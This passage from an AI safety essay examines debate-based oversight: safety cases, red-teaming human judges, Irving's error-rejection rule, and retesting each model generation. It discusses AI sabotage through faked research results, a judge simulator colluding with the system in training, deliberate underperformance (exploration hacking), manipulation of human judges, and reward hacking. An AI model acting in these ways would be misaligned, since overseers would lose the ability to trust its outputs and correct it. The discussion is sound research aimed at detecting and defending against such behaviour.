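By contrast, self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* made verdicts more accurate, but each model also learned to argue for correct answers. To get the strongest attacker its model can provide, a red team would have to reward only wins for the wrong answer. Otherwise the model may raise its approval by becoming more accurate, as it did in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, and the judge would not face a better liar.

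## What a safety argument can do with red-team evidence

However hard a test is, its result must still support some claim about the system a developer wants to use. Engineers set out such claims in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a system trained by debate, and tests of judges support two of its claims.

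### Where judge tests enter the debate safety case

The imagined system is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The danger is sabotage, such as faked results. Buhl and colleagues rest their argument on four claims:

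1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. Further training during use keeps this error rate from drifting upwards.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

Judge tests bear on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation, M, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. Running M would take far too much compute, so debate is meant to reach nearly the same answers by following one branch. Obfuscated arguments could prevent that, but even matching M's answers perfectly would be useless if those answers were wrong.

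M's answers are mostly true if step-by-step argument is a good way of finding the truth, the judges' answers are accurate, and small changes in those answers don't overturn the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues would support the second condition with trial debates, which would have to show that people's systematic error stays below some bound.

Red-teaming supports a different claim, that these conditions cover every way M could fail. The weaknesses it finds may lie outside the judge. A debater might define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and a judge who sees only one of the subclaims can't catch it. Buhl and colleagues concede that prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Human debaters at OpenAI had found much the same trick in their argument about the iceberg, so red teams can evidently find such gaps. Failing to find a gap is much weaker evidence that none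 exists, as with any failed attack, and the sketch calls for "enough" red-teaming without saying how much is enough.

The judge in most training debates would be a model that simulates human judgement, so the safety case also needs a bound on how far the model's judgements can differ from real people's. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about a simulator that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Tests on people can't detect this. A developer would have to red-team the simulator as well, though an attacker can easily question it millions of times.

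### Doubts about the trial debates

Nobody knows how much systematic error is tolerable. The fourth claim gives one way to think about it. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions and calculate how likely the system is to take that many. As an invented example, suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes ten bad ones. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in ten million when the error rate is 0.1%, in 3% of runs when it is 0.5%, and in over 99% of runs when it is 2%. The system's error rate isn't the same as the judges', but it probably can't fall much below the share of questions on which judges reliably reward a wrong answer. Trial debates would therefore have to measure that share quite precisely.

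Existing experiments were too small to separate systematic from random error, which requires many people to judge the same debate. Liu and colleagues planned for five judges per manipulated debate. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, at least four of the five would be wrong in about 3% of debates, or about two of the 64. Those two debates would look like systematic failures even though the errors were random.

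The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the runs. UK AISI's alignment team warns in its research agenda that the worst case is a system that can control when it fails. At an error rate of 0.5%, a hundred runs contain about 500 errors, and ten of them in one run would be enough. Resetting the data centre is meant to make it harder for the system to coordinate across runs.

Buhl and colleagues would also put the finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, five debates would all pass it once in 100,000 times. But if the paper exploits a bias that all the judges share, five debates give little more protection than one. Carro and colleagues found that when the judges on a panel were copies of one model and most held the same false belief, majority voting preserved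 the error and larger panels didn't help.

Trial debates also need questions with known answers, and judges who do well on these may do worse on others. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only whether debate gives a weak judge a better signal on tasks whose answers can be checked, which is a prerequisite of the safety case. The agent in the safety case would work on questions whose best answer may stay in dispute, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its context. For such questions, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases, but they admit there may be unknown ones.

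Liu and colleagues' experiment could not have found an unknown bias, because they chose from biases that at least two of their sources discussed. They also dropped biases that are hard to exploit through text alone, and their screening with model judges would have removed any trick that works only on people. An attacker that learns from human verdicts doesn't need a list of biases, so it could exploit one that no one has identified.

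Buhl and colleagues also limit the strength of the debaters by assuming that the system is not "extremely superhuman". They use this assumption to argue that the system couldn't manipulate its own training process and that its position inside the company is low-stakes. The limit makes the testers' task easier, since the anticipated attacker is only somewhat stronger than the best available one. But a system slightly better than people at research could be far better at persuading them, and current models are already more persuasive than experts in text conversation.

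The limit on subject matter is probably more useful. The system answers only questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. Buhl and colleagues expect less emotional and moral bias on these questions, but they still call good human input one of the most challenging parts of the argument, and they don't think anyone could make a strong safety case from the sketch yet.

### Letting the opponent choose the errors

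Trial debates measure how often judges are wrong against a particular attacker. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving starts instead from an assumption about people. He supposes that they answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. If $H(x)$ is a person's answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ is a distribution that states how common each question is, the assumption is

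$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

He then changes the rules of debate to protect against any set of errors of that size:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks some of the questions that the judge could receive as rejected.
3. The classifier may reject at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from $\mu$.
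4. The debate proceeds, and the judge answers the questions that it raises.
5. Whenever the classifier rejects one of these questions, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice defends a false statement and has found questions on which people are reliably wrong. By assumption, these questions make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions, so Bob can reject exactly those and put in the right answers, which defeats her argument. If her statement is true, Bob can also replace some correct answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions.

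Under this rule, experimenters don't have to simulate the strongest attacker. A better liar can find more of the judge's errors but can't add to them, because the assumption already covers every question anyone could ask a person, including manipulatively worded ones. In Irving's model, a question contains everything the judge reads, so padding a question makes it a separate question. If people rarely encounter questions padded that way, Bob can reject all of them at once.

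Bob still has to know where the errors are, so the rule depends on a matched opponent, as ordinary debate does. If Alice finds a human weakness that Bob can't recognise, he won't reject it. Irving expects something meaningful to hold for debaters with realistic limits, but he isn't confident. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, objected that human errors aren't confined to a fixed set of hard questions, since people also make more mistakes when tired, rushed or ill. Some of this is random and averages out, but a debater could prolong the debate until the judge was tired, causing errors on questions the judge would normally get right.

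The rule makes some true statements impossible to defend. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1% and Alice's case depends on one question of a kind that makes up 0.2% of all questions. Bob rejects that kind and wins. If she has six independent lines of support, each depending on a different kind of question with a 0.2% share, Bob can reject only five of them, and she wins with the sixth. The rule therefore favours claims with several independent kinds of evidence over those that depend on a single unusual judgement.

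Bob could not write his classifier down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests that the developer instead make a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject it, resetting him each time so that his answers can't drift. To check that Cliff doesn't reject too much, the developer also asks him about a random sample of ordinary questions. Cliff has to foresee every weak spot before the debate begins, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

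### Natural and induced questions

The fraction $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only for a specified distribution $\mu$. This could be the natural distribution of questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. Irving warns that the two can be very different, because debaters may concentrate on strange questions that people almost never encounter.

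If judges are wrong on 1% of natural questions and the debaters make exactly those questions 50 times as common, judges are wrong on 50% of the questions in debates. If the debaters make them 100 times as common, judges could be wrong every time. In general, if judges are wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of natural questions and no question becomes more than $k$ times as common, the error rate can rise as high as $k\varepsilon$. An attacker beat the Go program KataGo in a similar way, by repeatedly steering games towards ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged.

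Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't address this problem. Their debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned, so the experiment measured average performance. Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who argue that what matters is the worst case over all the claims a dishonest debater could steer towards.

The rejection rule can still work despite steering if the developer knows the natural distribution and enforces the 1% limit against it. Bob can then reject all of the questions that people get wrong, even if they make up half of what the judge sees. But the developer may not know the natural distribution, in which case they can't check whether Bob is staying within his limit. They always know the induced distribution, because they can see which questions the trained debaters ask. Measuring $\varepsilon$ against the induced distribution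 makes the limit easy to enforce, but it also makes it much harder to believe that people are wrong on only 1% of the questions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops a related idea for computations that consult a source of answers, called an oracle. It calls such a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers to its own queries are wrong. For example, a majority vote over 100 answers is robust if 90 of them agree, because five wrong answers can't change the result. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is not robust, since one wrong answer breaks it. Because the definition counts errors among the questions the computation asks, a developer who relied on it would need evidence about how judges perform on those questions.

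### Measuring the fraction

In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify $\varepsilon$ by experiment. Irving wanted an assumption that researchers could test, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no known answers to check theirs against.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. In some cases, people answer more accurately when they have more time, more expertise or a team, and a developer who knows $\mu$ can compare ordinary answers with these better ones. The other option, which Irving conceded "isn't amazing", is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little.

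Like sandwiching, this comparison misses the mistakes that both groups make. Suppose ordinary judges disagree with an expert team on 3% of questions, the team is right each time, and both are wrong on another 2%. The judges' real error rate is then 5%, but the comparison shows only 3%. Shared mistakes would also be the most useful to an attacker, because no amount of extra time or expertise of the same kind exposes them. The comparison is still worth making, since a large disagreement would refute a small value of $\varepsilon$.

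Irving's other option doesn't measure human error. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the system is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is at most 1%, the developer will choose 1%, and the protocol will seem to work even though its central assumption is false. The procedure does show how much usefulness the system loses when the developer is more cautious, which the developer needs to know anyway.

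Dai also doubted that many interesting questions have arguments robust enough to survive. He imagined an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one particular program. Almost all possible programs are irrelevant to that debate, so Bob can reject every relevant answer and stay far below his limit. Alice then loses unless she can prove the result without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this example. The example seems to fit research badly in one respect, because ordinary questions about arithmetic, code and graphs often bear on a new result, and Bob can't reject all of those. It fits much better when a conclusion depends on a judgement that nobody has had to make before.

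In the comments on UK AISI's forum version of the safety case, Irving accepted that the approach might not be competitive if the important questions are too far from the ones people can answer reliably. The protocol is supposed to report uncertainty in such cases, which is safe in itself, but a developer racing others may be tempted to use a less cautious system that answers everything.

### Retesting each generation

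A developer could make a short extrapolation for every new model instead of a single long one. In tests, the latest model would attack the judges who will supervise its successor, and the successor would then do the same for the model after it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a plan of this form for alignment research in general, in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The hope is that neighbouring generations differ little enough for the assessment to be reliable.

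In the invented example of fitted curves, the straight line and the logistic curve gave very different predictions at strength 6. At strength 3, one step beyond the data, they predict error rates of 12% and 14%, so it hardly matters which is right. But shorter steps don't protect against a new kind of strategy, which may appear between any two generations. The developer would then learn about it only once the stronger model existed, and only if that model used it in the test.

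The strongest available attacker might not argue as well as it can, because it will often be the system the developer wants to train or deploy. If better judges would work against that system's goals, it could argue badly on purpose. Buhl and colleagues discuss a related problem in training, called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it.

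Some of their proposed checks would work for red-teaming too. One is to sample many attempts from a weaker model that the developer trusts and keep the best. If the weaker model misleads judges more often than the new one, the new one is holding back or the testers have prompted it badly. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent soon starts winning much more, it had been overlooking or avoiding good replies. These checks give only lower bounds on a system's ability, and it could hold back a strategy that no weaker model can find. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. One commenter on the forum version argued that a complete solution would be nearly as hard as alignment.

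Retesting also uses up questions. Every round needs questions whose answers the testers know and the judges don't, and which the new model can argue about well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using tasks that only experts can check, and completed research that is too recent for the model to have seen in training. Both sources consist of questions that people have already settled. The agent's most important work would be on unsettled questions, and success on settled ones may not carry over to them.

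Five good results in a row are also weaker evidence if every round used the same question types, judges and attack methods. The same paper makes this point about AI-written research, where ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may all depend on one mistaken assumption. Developers could reduce the problem by having a new red team design each round from scratch, though all the judges would still be human and might share the same weaknesses.

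Testing once per generation may also be too infrequent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for focusing on the moment of deployment, whereas older safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risk throughout a system's life. In the debate sketch, the system keeps training while in use, so within a single generation the debaters can become stronger than the attackers used to test the judge.

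*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives an idea of what continuous testing would involve, as it tracked the model judge's accuracy throughout training. A weakened judge that was given a rebuttal started out less accurate than the standard judge, which was given only a critique, but both lost accuracy at about the same rate. A single test at the start would have shown the difference in accuracy but missed the decline.

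### Whether tests on current models can be enough

UK AISI thinks "pure empirics based on current models may be too weak" to establish safety, while a full formal proof may be too hard. It wants to combine mathematical arguments about what training converges to with experiments that check the arguments' assumptions on real people and models. The best reason for this view is that experiments can test judges only against attackers that exist, while a theorem about an equilibrium covers every strategy available to the debaters. If the theorem depends on an assumption such as Irving's, researchers can test that assumption on questions people can already answer, without building a superhuman debater.

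But theory also misses some problems. The institute acknowledges that experiments exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Its response, prover-estimator debate, has since appeared in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which models human judgement as an oracle that answers in a single step. A real judge has to read the arguments, gets bored and can be flattered, and we can't tell from the mathematics how much these differences matter.

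Sceptics expect both approaches to fail because they regard human raters as inherently manipulable. Their best reason is that people's mistakes follow regular patterns. A system rewarded for predicting human approval does better if it learns those mistakes along with the sound judgements, and a more capable system should learn them more thoroughly. In a 2017 example, a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A commenter on UK AISI's forum version expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" rather than explaining difficult truths.

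The sceptics seem to overstate their case when they treat good results with current models as almost worthless because those models have barely begun to exploit their raters. The robot hand had no opponent to point out the trick, and several of the experiments with debaters found that an opponent improves verdicts. In the same discussion, a member of the institute's side replied that debaters in recursive debate can lose over a single manipulative step, which they could bury among many claims in an ordinary debate, but was unsure whether this would be enough. Nobody has yet trained strong debaters for long against human judges, so the sceptics' prediction is untested as well.

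The two sides predict different trends in the share of induced questions that judges get wrong. If honest play wins, this share should stay low or fall as debaters train, because the opponent learns to expose each trick. If the sceptics are right, it should rise as debaters find the questions people misjudge. A developer could estimate it at intervals by giving a sample of the judges' questions to experts with much more time. The experts would miss errors that they and the judges both make, so a rising share would be strong evidence for the sceptics, while a low share would be only moderate evidence against them.
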